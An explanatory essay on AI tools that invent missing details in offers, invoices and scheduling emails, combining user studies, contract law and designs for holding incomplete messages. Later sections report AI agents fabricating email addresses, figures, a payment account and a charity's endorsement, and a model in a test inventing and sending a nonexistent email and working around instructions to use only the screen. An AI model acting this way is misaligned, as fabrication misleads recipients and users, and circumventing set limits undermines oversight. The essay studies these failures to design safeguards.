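A sender can also notice that a draft differs from what she would have written and leave it alone. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Editing with AI*, a study of nine ophthalmologists in India who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. For each question, the researchers collected one answer written from scratch, one made by editing a GPT-4o draft directly, and one made by typing instructions for GPT-4o to change its draft, for 432 answers in all.

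The doctors edited 23.6% of the drafts when they could change the text themselves and 35.4% when they had to give instructions. Most of the drafts were accurate, so leaving one unedited was often reasonable. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer was produced, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, complete and safe than those written from scratch.

One doctor described a draft that told patients they could take a "head bath" after one week. He would have said two weeks, but he left the figure in because it was "not completely wrong", and said he had edited only where he strongly disagreed. The decorator might treat a 25% deposit the same way. She might have asked for 30% if she had written the email herself, but 25% is a normal deposit and the rest of the email is ready to send.

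In this case, the sender notices the number, but automation bias leads them to change it only if they think "this is wrong", rather than whenever they think "this isn't what I would say". Dana receives a deposit that the decorator has accepted, and it would be hard to call the amount an error, even though it differs from the one she would have chosen.

The doctors took 52 seconds on average to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds with direct editing. When they changed the draft, though, direct editing took 50 seconds, so most of the time saved came from drafts they accepted unchanged. Any error they failed to notice in those drafts went into the answer.

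Changing a draft by instruction took 85 seconds, and Sharma and colleagues found that it sometimes introduced new errors. So if the decorator asks the tool to change the price and recalculate the deposit, she has to check that it hasn't altered anything else. The researchers' interface helped with this by showing additions in green and deletions in red.

### Highlighting doubtful text

If senders skim, the tool could mark the words most likely to be wrong. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of choosing those words with 30 programmers who were correcting AI-written code. One version highlighted the code to which the model had given the lowest probability. The other highlighted the code that a programmer was most likely to change, which the researchers estimated from the edits nine other programmers had made to the same code.

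Highlighting by probability did no better than showing the code without highlights. Highlighting by likely edits led to faster work and more targeted changes. In one example, the probability method marked a function's name, which could have been many things but wasn't necessarily wrong. The likely-edits method marked a "1" that should have been "−1".

The successful method had an unusual advantage because the researchers built it from corrections to the same tasks they used in the test. An email tool would have to learn from senders' edits to other emails. It would probably learn that senders often change prices, and then mark the decorator's price even when she had supplied it herself.

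*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) was a more realistic test. In the main part, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, some of them by inverting numbers. Six translators saw no highlights. The others saw highlights based on a model trained on human error annotations, the translation model's own uncertainty, or earlier translators' agreement about which passages needed changing.

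To measure uncertainty, the researchers ran the translation model ten times, randomly switching off parts of it on each run. They then calculated how much the probability of each word varied:

uncertainty(*w*) = Var(log P₁(*w*), …, log P₁₀(*w*))

Here P₁ to P₁₀ are the probabilities of the word *w* in the ten runs, given the text around it. A word scores highly if its probability changes a lot from run to run.

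Translators with highlights edited 16% to 20% more of the critical errors than those without. The uncertainty method was the only one that marked all 13 errors in both languages. But most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several found them distracting. Only six translators used each type of highlight, so individual differences could explain some of the gain. The Italian group edited more than twice as much with highlights as without, while the Dutch group edited a third less.

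The perfect score for uncertainty probably overstates how well it would flag invented values. The researchers planted the errors before they calculated the highlights, so the translation model was scoring words it hadn't generated. In the decorator's email, the model generated the 25% itself, quite possibly because that was the most likely figure. The translators could also check the numbers against the English text beside the translation, whereas the decorator's instruction contains no deposit to check against.

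### Low probability and missing support

The difference between an improbable word and an unsupported one matters more for correspondence than for code. The table gives made-up probabilities for some of the words in the email to Dana. One tool highlights words with a probability below 0.3, and the other highlights specific details with no support in the instruction or records.

| Words in the draft | Probability (illustrative) | Highlighted as improbable | Highlighted as unsupported |
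|---|---|---|---|
| "glad", when "happy" would do | 0.25 | Yes | No |
| £4,850 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Monday | 0.80 | No | Yes |
| 25% | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| £1,212.50 | 0.95 | No | Yes |

The first tool catches the price because so many prices were possible, but it also marks a harmless choice of adjective. It misses Monday and 25%, which are conventional guesses, and £1,212.50, which the model can calculate from figures it has already written. The more conventional an invented value is, the less likely this tool is to mark it. Running the model several times and looking for disagreement has a similar weakness. *SpanUQ* (2026), a paper on marking uncertain passages, acknowledges that the uncertainty measured this way is lowest for confident errors, where the model repeats the same false claim every time.

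Highlighting unsupported values shows the sender the result of a provenance check. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a system that does this for summaries, linking words in the summary to their evidence in the source and marking those that lack it. In one example, the summary states that a law applies to employers with "twenty or more" employees, while the source has "four to fifteen". The system marks "twenty" and points the reader to the relevant passage.

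The system does use probability, but it measures how predictable a word is from the passage that should support it. "Twenty" may be a likely number in a sentence about employment law and still be hard to predict from "four to fifteen". The decorator's case is slightly different because her instruction contains no percentage that could contradict the 25%. The tool therefore has no passage to show her and should indicate that.

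### Do people act on the highlights?

*CARE* (2026) describes software that flags invented and omitted content in AI-written medical summaries. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, edited summaries with and without the flags. With the flags, they removed or rewrote 56% of the invented sentences, but they edited flagged and unflagged sentences at similar rates. They also detected somewhat more of the omitted content, though the gain was not statistically significant. Only 17.7% of the omission flags matched the reference labels. A test on three co-authors can't settle whether senders catch invented details, but it suggests that a flag may not change what the reader does.

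Explaining why statements are flagged as doubtful may help senders catch invented details. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people were asked to check AI-written background material before passing it to a teammate. They could check only five statements per text. One text had a label of low, medium or high support beside each sentence. The other came with a ranked list of doubtful points, each with an explanation and a suggestion for checking it.

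With plain labels, people spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements that were correct. With the ranked list, that average fell to 0.13, and the whole task took 22 minutes instead of 29. Their accuracy in judging the statements rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Everyone had some form of marking, so the experiment doesn't show whether either version was better than no marking.

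The decorator would probably find the note "25%: your instruction gives no deposit" more useful than a yellow background, because she would know straight away that she had a decision to make and wouldn't need to look anything up.

Showing the support for a value may make senders too ready to trust it. *HoT* (2025) reports a test in which people judged AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. They decided about 15 seconds faster when the supporting facts were highlighted, but the highlights also tended to make them believe the answer was right. If a drafting tool marks £4,600 in green with a link to the October quotation, the decorator may be less likely to remember Dana's call about the paint.

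*SpanUQ* warns that readers of a partly highlighted text may assume somebody has checked the rest. If £4,850, Monday and 25% were highlighted in the email to Dana, the decorator might correct all three without considering whether the offer should mention VAT.

### Does the decorator know her own price?

The decorator should catch a wrong price more often than the physicians caught their errors, though nobody has measured by how much. She worked out the price of £5,200 herself, so she only has to compare the number in the draft with the one she remembers. Her email also has just three sentences and very few figures. A physician has to judge medical advice for another person, and sometimes has to notice that a warning is missing.

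Her advantage shrinks when the wrong value is close to the right one. She would surely notice £48,500, but she might read past £5,020 because it has the same digits as her own price, £5,200, which she expects to see. A wrong account number is even harder to catch, since few people know theirs by heart and a wrong digit doesn't stand out.

Whether the sender catches an invented date depends on what else she is thinking about. If she has in mind another job that runs until Tuesday, she will see the problem with Monday. If she wrote the instruction in a hurry between two visits, she may not think about the other job until that week arrives.

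The decorator never settled on a percentage for the deposit, so she has no advantage there. She has even less reason to object to the draft's figure than the doctor with the "head bath", who had a figure of his own and still left the draft's unchanged.

A colleague who sends the saved draft has no price in mind either, so they find a plausible £4,850 almost as hard to question as Dana does.

### An experiment on offers and invoices

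An experiment to measure this would need people who send offers and invoices for a living and know their own prices. Students with a made-up price list wouldn't be suitable, because the sender's own knowledge is the main thing to test. The participants would type short instructions for about 20 messages based on their recent jobs, and the finished messages would go to researchers instead of customers.

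Most of the drafts should be correct, because participants would soon start hunting for errors if every draft contained one. The researchers could plant a wrong value in two of the 20 drafts, varying whether it was a price, date, name or account number. They should invent some of the wrong values and copy others from an old document, since copied values may be harder to catch. They would randomly assign each participant to plain filled drafts, filled drafts with a note of the assumptions, or filled drafts with unsupported values highlighted. Another group would write the messages without AI, because people also mistype their own prices.

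The main result would be the *catch rate*, the share of planted values that senders correct before sending. The researchers should also measure how long people take and how many correct values they change by mistake. Afterwards, they should ask each participant what price or date they would have given, to distinguish people who never noticed a wrong value from those who noticed it but left it unchanged.

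The deposit needs a different test because it has no correct value. The researchers could randomly give people a draft with a 20% deposit, a 30% deposit or a placeholder. If people who saw 30% sent messages with higher deposits than people who saw 20%, the draft must have influenced them. The deposits people typed over the placeholder would show what they choose without a suggestion.

The study would have to be much larger than the one with physicians. To estimate a catch rate near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the researchers would need about

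1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384 planted values

With two errors per participant, that means 192 people for each kind of draft. The true number would be higher, because people tend to catch both errors or miss both, depending on how careful they are. The 20 physicians encountered only 80 planted errors in total.

Some participants should also send drafts that a colleague started. They would have the same files as the colleague but no memory of the price, so comparing them with participants who send their own drafts would show how much a sender's memory helps catch invented details.

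## What happens when the recipient relies on a wrong or missing figure

Suppose the decorator meant to charge £5,200 but sends the email on Saturday without noticing the invented figure of £4,850. Dana replies "Yes, go ahead" that afternoon. On Sunday the decorator notices the price and wants the other £350. Whether she can get it depends mainly on what Dana could have known when accepting.

English courts interpret an offer as a reasonable person in the recipient's position would have understood it. The sender's private intention normally doesn't count, because the recipient sees only the message. If it did, Dana could never safely clear the second floor, since the decorator might later say she'd had another price in mind. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the sender or a tool wrote the wrong figure.

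Until Dana accepts, the mistake is easy to fix. English law generally lets a sender withdraw an offer as long as the withdrawal reaches the recipient before she accepts, so an email saying "Sorry, that should be £5,200" would have been enough on Saturday morning. By Sunday the decorator needs either Dana's agreement or a legal ground for getting out of the contract.

### A mistake the buyer must have noticed

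The sellers found a way out in *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, which the High Court in London decided in 1939. Colin & Shields, a firm of hide merchants, had been discussing Argentine hare skins with Hartog, a Belgian furrier. On 3 November they quoted him 10 old pence per skin for winter hares. On 23 November they offered him 10,000 of these skins at 10 pence per *pound*. According to the offer, 100 skins weighed 16 kilograms, which is about 35.3 pounds, so each skin would cost

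35.3 × 10 / 100 ≈ 3.5 pence

or about a third of the earlier price. Hartog accepted, having arranged on the day of the offer to resell skins at 11 pence per pound, and later sued the merchants for breaking the contract.

The judge ruled for the merchants. The trade generally priced these skins by the piece, and all the earlier discussions had used per-piece prices. The judge concluded that Hartog must have realised, and did in fact know, that there was a mistake, so Hartog couldn't hold the merchants to the offer.

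The merchants in *Hartog* had meant one price and written another. English law gives much less protection to a sender who meant the price and later regrets it. If the decorator read £4,850, thought it was enough and then found that the paint cost more than she expected, she would have misjudged the job and couldn't rely on *Hartog*. She couldn't rely on it for the deposit either, because she had no percentage in mind and so can't show that she meant something other than 25%.

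### A wrong price that looks right

A wrong figure is harder to take back when it is believable. In *Redevco UK One Limited v W H Smith Plc* (2008), a case in the High Court of Justice in Northern Ireland, W H Smith was renting a shop in Belfast for £745,000 a year, and its surveyor, Christopher Callan, was arguing that the rent shouldn't rise. On 4 January 2007 he sent the landlord's surveyor, Alan Wilson, a settlement offer. Callan meant to offer the existing rent, but the letter gave the figure as £775,000, in both numbers and words. A second person in his office normally checked such letters, but nobody had checked this one.

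Wilson was very surprised, because five weeks earlier Callan had valued the premises at about £718,000 a year. But he soon came to think W H Smith was offering more to avoid the delay and uncertainty of arbitration. A colleague thought the extra £30,000, about 4%, was "go away" money. Wilson advised the landlord to accept immediately, since W H Smith could withdraw the offer at any time. Callan discovered his mistake when the acceptance arrived four days after his letter.

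W H Smith's barrister accepted that Wilson had been honest, but argued that the circumstances amounted in law to knowledge of the mistake. Whether or not that argument succeeds, an experienced recipient noticed that the figure was odd and still found a business reason for it. The dispute took 21 months to reach a judgment.

Dana has even less reason for doubt. The £4,850 is about 7% below the price the decorator intended, but Dana has never seen that price and might suppose the decorator wants work before Christmas. A court would probably hold the decorator to £4,850, but neither is likely to sue over £350, so the decorator would have to ask for the difference as a favour.

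The outdated £4,600 from the October quotation might leave her better off. If she told Dana on the phone in November that the harder-wearing paint would add £600, Dana has good reason to know that £4,600 is wrong. If Dana accepted it without comment, that would be much closer to what Hartog did.

An invented price can also be too high. If the price in the draft were £5,900, Dana might hire someone else, and the decorator would never find out why.

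### An offer with no price

If the email has no price, Dana can see that she needs to ask. If she doesn't ask, the result depends on the country and on what the sender is selling.

In the United States, section 2-305 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, lets a buyer and seller of goods make a contract without settling the price, if they intend to. The buyer then owes a price that is reasonable at the time of delivery. If they intended to be bound only once they had agreed on a price, and never do, there is no contract. So an Ohio paint supplier who offers a regular customer 200 tins but forgets to state the price may still have made a sale.

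The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods, which applies mainly to sales between businesses in different member countries, has a stricter basic rule. Under Article 14, a proposal is definite enough to be an offer if it identifies the goods and fixes the quantity and price or provides a way to determine them. A price given as "our list price on the day of dispatch" would be definite enough. An email from a German supplier to a French customer that didn't mention price might not be an offer at all. But if the parties have validly made a contract without a price, Article 55 supplies the price generally charged for such goods. Lawyers disagree about how the two articles fit together.

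Both rules concern goods, but the decorator is selling a service in England. Under section 15 of the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982, a business customer whose contract leaves the charge open must pay a reasonable one. If Dana accepted an email with no price and the decorator painted the offices, the decorator could probably claim something near the market rate, though the two of them might disagree about what that was. If the contract contains an invented £4,850, Dana loses that protection because the charge is no longer open.

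No equivalent rule covers a missing deposit. If the email doesn't require a deposit, Dana doesn't owe one. If it requires one without stating the amount, she has to write back before she can pay.

If the price is only an estimate, Dana accepts the work but not a fixed sum when she says yes. If the whole offer is "subject to confirmation", an English court would probably find that neither side is bound until the decorator confirms, so Dana could still hire someone else. But calling a figure an estimate doesn't excuse carelessness. In *Esso Petroleum v Mardon* (1976), the Court of Appeal held Esso liable to a tenant who had relied on its careless forecast of a filling station's sales when he took the lease.

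### What the tribunal decided in Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a customer who relied on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

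Moffatt paid 794.98 Canadian dollars to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and 845.38 to fly back, and had applied for the reduced fare by 17 November. Air Canada refused, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything there. The link to the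 right policy didn't help the airline, because customers had no reason to trust one part of the site over another.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages should have been $20 higher. The decision puts the cost of the two tickets at $1,630.36, but the prices it lists add up to $1,640.36. It also puts the outward flight at the reduced fare at $474.23, when the fare, charges and tax it gives come to $464.23. With both sums corrected, the damages are

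$1,640.36 − ($464.23 + $505.25) = $670.88

The tribunal had also "corrected" Moffatt's calculation by $10, although Moffatt had added up the ticket prices correctly. Recalculating every sum, the last step of the provenance check, would have caught both errors.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, is weaker authority than its fame suggests. In a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never decided whether a disclaimer would have protected it. The airline also did not explain how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the chatbot may not have used a language model.

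No Air Canada employee approved the chatbot's answer to Moffatt, whereas the decorator can read the draft before choosing to send it, so she could hardly argue that the tool was responsible. Dana's claim would also be simpler than Moffatt's because, once she has accepted the offer, she can rely on the contract without proving that anyone was careless. Carelessness would matter for a false statement outside the contract, and sending a draft unread would be strong evidence of it.

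### Later rulings on AI-written statements

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) concludes courts now agree that a company is responsible for its model's output, but it cites only one ruling, *Moffatt*. Two decisions from 2026 had different results, partly because the claimants asked for different things.

In January, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim against an AI developer. Sixth Tone reports that the developer's system had invented a university campus and told a user named Liang that it would compensate him if it was wrong. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, the promised sum was 100,000 yuan, and Liang sued for 9,999. The court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding promise on its own and that the developer hadn't authorised it to make one for the company. Neither side appealed, according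 to the law firm Gowling WLG. The ruling might protect the maker of the decorator's drafting tool, but it wouldn't protect the decorator, because she adopts the email by sending it.

In May, a German court ruled against a company whose chatbot made false statements about medical specialist titles. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* explains that the company denied responsibility for the chatbot's answers, but the court found that they violated unfair competition law. The claimant wanted an injunction to stop the statements, so the case doesn't settle what the company would owe a patient who relied on them.

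### Attributing an automated message to someone

The UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force in a country until that country copies it into its own legislation. The guide published with it (UNCITRAL, 2025) starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output.

Article 7 lets the parties agree how to attribute what a system does. If they haven't agreed, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Actions include making an offer and setting a time or an amount. Attribution only identifies the person behind the message, and what that person owes depends on other law.

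Article 8, which countries can leave out, gives the user a limited escape. The recipient can't rely on an automated action if both of these are true:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the recipient knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

The second condition is close to the rule in *Hartog*. An invented £4,850 would fail it, because Dana has no reason to suspect anything. It might also fail the first, since Google and others warn that their drafting tools can get facts wrong. A price of £48.50 would easily meet the second condition. The 80% discount code that a customer got from a chatbot in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* might meet it too. The owner refunded the customer's deposit and cancelled the order.

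The Model Law probably wouldn't cover the decorator's email, even in a country that had adopted it. It defines an automated system as one that can act without a person having to review its actions or intervene. A tool that sent offers by itself would meet that definition, even if someone supervised it. But the decorator's tool only writes drafts, and nothing reaches Dana until the decorator sends it, so the mistake in the email would come under ordinary contract law.

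Businesses that often deal with each other can agree in advance what happens when a system gets a figure wrong. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this, but the May version was a working draft that the European Law Institute hadn't approved.

### Invoices

An invoice is normally a request for money the customer already owes, so an error in it doesn't change the agreed price. If Dana accepted £5,200 and the invoice is for £4,850, the decorator can still ask for the other £350.

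| Wrong detail | How the error surfaces | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Dana's accounts department compares the invoice with the offer, or the decorator notices when she does her books | The decorator, with a corrected invoice or a credit note |
| Due date | Dana queries a date earlier than the one agreed, or pays later than the decorator expected | The decorator, though the agreed date still applies |
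| Bank account | The payment fails, or the decorator chases Dana for money she has already sent | Either of them before payment; afterwards they need the banks' help |

A correct invoice can reveal a misunderstanding about the offer. In *Engineering Plastics v J Mercer & Sons*, a New Zealand case from 1984, a supplier quoted "$644.96/c" for 4,000 rubber rings, meaning per hundred. The customer took it for the total price. It expected a bill of about $1,700, including a tooling charge of $1,072.50, and received one for $27,246.42. By then the supplier had ordered the rings from the American manufacturer.

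The bank account is the most dangerous detail to invent. British banks usually check the payee's name against the account before a transfer, so Dana may get a warning, but she could dismiss it if the invoice plainly came from the decorator. Her bank would have to make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but might fail. The decorator would also find it hard to demand a second payment, because Dana had followed the instructions on the invoice.

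Blanks on an invoice do less harm, since a missing account number only delays the payment. If two UK businesses haven't agreed a due date, payment between them is usually due within 30 days.

If the amount is still uncertain, the decorator can mark the whole document "draft, not for payment", but asking for an "estimated total" isn't useful. "Bank details to follow" also works, because Dana can't pay until she has the right account.

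### Scheduling emails

Either person can correct a wrong date with one short email until somebody turns up on the wrong day, but the mistake can quickly become expensive to correct. Moffatt bought the first ticket on the day the chatbot answered and flew the next day. Someone who receives an invented meeting date could also buy a non-refundable train ticket that afternoon.

A recipient who relies on an email arranging a meeting may have less legal protection than one who relies on an offer. If Dana accepted a decorator's offer to start on Monday and the decorator came on Wednesday, Dana could claim under the contract for the cost of an empty floor. An email that only arranges a meeting usually creates no contract. In England, a recipient who lost a £120 train fare by relying on such an email would have to show that the sender owed her a duty of care, which is hard for an ordinary meeting.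 She would probably bear the cost unless the sender offered to pay.

If an email gives no day, the recipient asks for one. A missing time zone is harder to notice. When someone in London writes "Tuesday at 3 pm" to a client in New York, each may assume it means their own local time.

A recipient who sees "to be confirmed" knows not to buy the ticket yet, but the warning applies only to the detail it covers. If the email reads "Monday 14 December, time to be confirmed", Dana will take the day as settled and start moving people's desks. The provisional time could even make an invented Monday more convincing, because it suggests that the decorator checked which details were certain.

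## When the system sends the message without review

In every case so far, the decorator could read the email before Dana did. Suppose that in January the decorator connects her mailbox to an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal by itself. She tells it to answer new enquiries while she is out painting. At ten one morning an accountant emails to ask the price of repainting a waiting room, and by five past ten the agent has replied with a price in the decorator's name.

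If the agent invented that price, nobody had a chance to correct it before it reached the accountant, who may rely on it. A note listing the agent's assumptions doesn't help if the decorator opens it after the email has gone. A placeholder alone doesn't help either, because the accountant would receive [total price, £].

The agent can still ask a clarifying question if it waits for the answer. It can send the email, ask the decorator for the price, or hold the email until somebody has dealt with the missing price. It would usually ask and hold the email at the same time, since the decorator may not see the question until lunch.

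The agent can also send an honest reply that needs no figure, such as "Thank you for your enquiry. I will send you a price once I have checked the details." This is often a good first reply. But if the agent adds "by Thursday", it has invented a date.

### Invented addresses in the AI Village

The AI Village is a long-running project in which AI agents, each with a computer and internet access, share a group chat and work on open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in late 2025 when four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained errors or fabrications. The agents also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

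The addresses are strictly missing details, because an email can't be sent without one. Inventing them mostly limited the damage, since nobody receives an email sent to an unused address. But if the decorator's agent guessed at Dana's address, the email could reach a stranger, who would then know what Dana's firm was paying.

Some of the emails promoted a puzzle game, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up figures for how many people were playing it. Its written reasoning at that point contained only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". This resembles the decorator's invented price, except that the emails didn't need the figures, so the agent could have left them out without asking anyone.

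Most of the fabrications that Tekofsky quotes didn't come from missing details. The agents were also promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, turned it down in separate replies to two of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus 4.1 had the rejection in its own notes, so a rule that made agents ask about missing details wouldn't have prevented the false claim.

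Supervising an agent only for its first few emails may not reveal whether it will fabricate later. The emails about the game mostly started out accurate and began to include fabrications after five to ten messages, although Sonnet 4.5's contained false claims from the start. A person who approved the first five and then switched to automatic sending could have missed most of the false claims. For the same reason, the seven truthful emails from Gemini 2.5 Pro don't show that it would have stayed accurate over 70. The project has since instructed its agents not to send unsolicited emails.

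### The payment account in Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, setting the prices and answering employees' messages. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time Claude told them to pay into an account it had made up.

Anthropic's published excerpt from the agent's instructions includes the agent's name and email address, the location of the stock and the opening balance, but no payment account. The full instructions may have included one. If they didn't, the agent filled in a missing detail that customers needed, and what it supplied was false. Anthropic doesn't report how long this went on, whether the account existed or whether anyone paid into it.

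The agent also quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research, sometimes below cost. Those prices are similar to the decorator's £4,850. The shop's many discounts are different because customers talked the agent into them and no detail was missing.

Anthropic thinks better instructions and tools would have prevented many of the agent's mistakes. The payment account is the same for every customer, so software can insert it from a setting the model can't change.

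### When an invented value becomes a record

An agent that works for weeks has to keep notes, and invented values can end up in them. In the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 got stuck while setting up a Twitter account and proposed a made-up name and password. When asked to create a personal website, it made up a person named Alex Doe. Tekofsky calls such values placeholders, although they look like real data.

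Software compresses the agents' notes. Tekofsky's explanation is that a fake value survives the compression but the reminder that it is fake doesn't, so o3 then treats the value as real. According to the account, o3 did this often and the other agents didn't, but the evidence given is screenshots rather than counts. Similarly, in Project Vend, the shop agent's notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

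The provenance check can mistake an invented detail for a retrieved one. If the decorator's agent invents a price on Monday and saves it in its notes, the check will find the price there on Tuesday and label it as retrieved. The same can happen with an invented price in an email the agent has already sent.

The check should accept only records that a person wrote or confirmed, or that came from outside, such as the accountant's own email. The software would have to mark everything the agent writes so that the check can exclude it. If the invented price has already gone out, the decorator also needs to know, because the accountant may be about to accept it.

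### Forwarding an email that doesn't exist

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The researchers had altered the computer so that the model couldn't complete its tasks as requested. One task was to forward an email that wasn't in the user's inbox. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote the email itself, using invented information, and sent it.

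Inventing a forwarded email can do more harm than inventing a price, because a forwarded email is supposed to contain someone else's words. Suppose the decorator tells her agent to forward Dana's approval of the paint colour to the supplier, but Dana hasn't approved it yet. If the agent makes up the approval, the supplier could mix 40 litres of paint in a colour Dana never approved.

The researchers tried several sets of instructions, some of which encouraged workarounds. Anthropic lists the invented email among behaviours that appeared under at least one set, so it may not have happened under ordinary instructions. But Opus 4.6 frequently found some kind of unapproved workaround even when its instructions discouraged it.

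Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also came out in February, occasionally invented the missing email too. Anthropic found that by default it used workarounds substantially more than earlier models, though an instruction against them easily reduced the problem. In April, Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview using an updated version of the test, and stated that the correct response to a missing email is to ask the user what to do. Mythos Preview used fewer workarounds than either February model and responded better to instructions.

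Anthropic shows the rates only in a chart. *Section 4a*, part of an unofficial online summary, puts them at 3.8% for Mythos Preview and 31.6% for Opus 4.6 when the instructions discouraged workarounds. *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, another page of the summary, gives rates of 24.6% for Mythos Preview and about 40% for both February models when the instructions encouraged workarounds. These figures cover all workarounds, so the rate for invented emails alone could be quite different. Still, they suggest that a business should explicitly tell its agent to stop and ask.

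While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw at least a few cases in which the model made up missing input data and carried on as if it had been provided. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, reports significantly less reckless behaviour overall, but people who tried the model before release still complained of fabricated data. Those inside Anthropic often saw it make an unsupported claim and then retract it. A retraction in a chat may well come in time, but an agent that has already emailed the accountant can only send a correction, which may not arrive before the accountant accepts.

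### Why these cases don't give a rate

None of this shows how often an agent handling ordinary correspondence sends an invented detail. A business that wanted to estimate the number would need

expected invented messages = *N* × *g* × *r*

where *N* is the number of messages, *g* is the share that lack a necessary detail, and *r* is the share of those in which the agent invents the detail and sends the message.

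Suppose a firm's agent handles 500 messages a month and 10% of them lack a needed detail. If *r* happened to match the workaround rate for Mythos Preview, the firm would send about two messages with invented details each month (500 × 0.1 × 0.038). At Opus 4.6's rate, it would send about 16.

Anthropic's researchers made every task in their test impossible, so *g* was 100% by design. The AI Village account counts emails but doesn't separate missing details from exaggeration, and Project Vend was a single shop run by a model that is now several generations old. A firm can at least estimate its own *g* by checking which of a few hundred past enquiries it could have answered from its records.

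### Holding the incomplete message

In Gong's sales software, an automated email with an empty field leaves the automatic sequence and waits on a salesperson's to-do list.

The decorator's agent writes whole emails without fields, so her system would need to treat an unsupported value as an empty field:

1. The agent writes the email and places it in a queue. Software runs the provenance check on it, including the recipient's address.
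2. If every value has support, the email goes out.
3. If a value has none, the software holds the email, puts a placeholder in the gap and asks the decorator for the value.
4. Messages that depend on the held email wait too. A reminder about a deposit shouldn't arrive before the offer that asks for it.
5. When she answers, the software recalculates any sums, checks that the dates haven't passed and sends the email.
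6. If she doesn't answer, the email stays where it is.

The agent should be able to send messages only by adding them to the queue. Blocking it from sending directly from the mailbox is more reliable than instructing it to wait for approval. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 frequently worked around broken web pages by running code or using hidden connections, although it had been instructed to use only the screen.

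Old records also need more caution when emails go out without review. Seeing £4,600 in a draft might have reminded the decorator of Dana's call about the paint, but she no longer sees the drafts. She could have the software hold any email that uses a price from a document more than, say, 30 days old, though this would also delay some emails with correct prices.

### How long held messages wait

If enquiries arrive evenly through the day and the decorator looks at the held messages every *T* hours, each one waits *T*/2 hours on average. With a check every four hours, that is two hours. If the software holds one email in ten, the average delay across all her emails is

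0.1 × 2 hours = 12 minutes

That average combines nine customers who get an immediate reply with a tenth who may wait four hours, or until Monday if the enquiry comes in on Friday evening. The tenth is also more likely to be asking about an unusual job, since the agent couldn't find the answer in her records.

An immediate acknowledgement without a price would tell the accountant that the enquiry had arrived, but it wouldn't help much with a meeting the next morning, and a reply at noon would come too late. The agent should send urgent questions to the decorator's phone. The software should mark a held email as expired once its date has passed, so that the decorator doesn't release it by mistake.

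### Does an approval prompt restore review?

The decorator could instead have the agent ask for approval before it sends anything. A person would then see every email, but might not check it. In the simulated exercise with patient messages, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. That evidence is indirect, since they were editing medical replies, not approving an agent's emails. But approving may well be harder, because the decorator never typed an instruction for the accountant's email and so may have no price in mind to compare with the one on the screen.

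The number of prompts matters too. If the agent prepares 40 emails a day, she needs 20 minutes to spend 30 seconds on each, but only two minutes if she taps Approve after three seconds. After a few weeks of sound emails, she will be tempted to approve them that quickly, and every email will still have a record of her approval.

She is more likely to pay attention to a prompt if it appears only for held messages and asks her to enter the missing value rather than confirm the message. But emails that pass the check are sent without review, so any missing value the check doesn't catch will go unnoticed before the email is sent.

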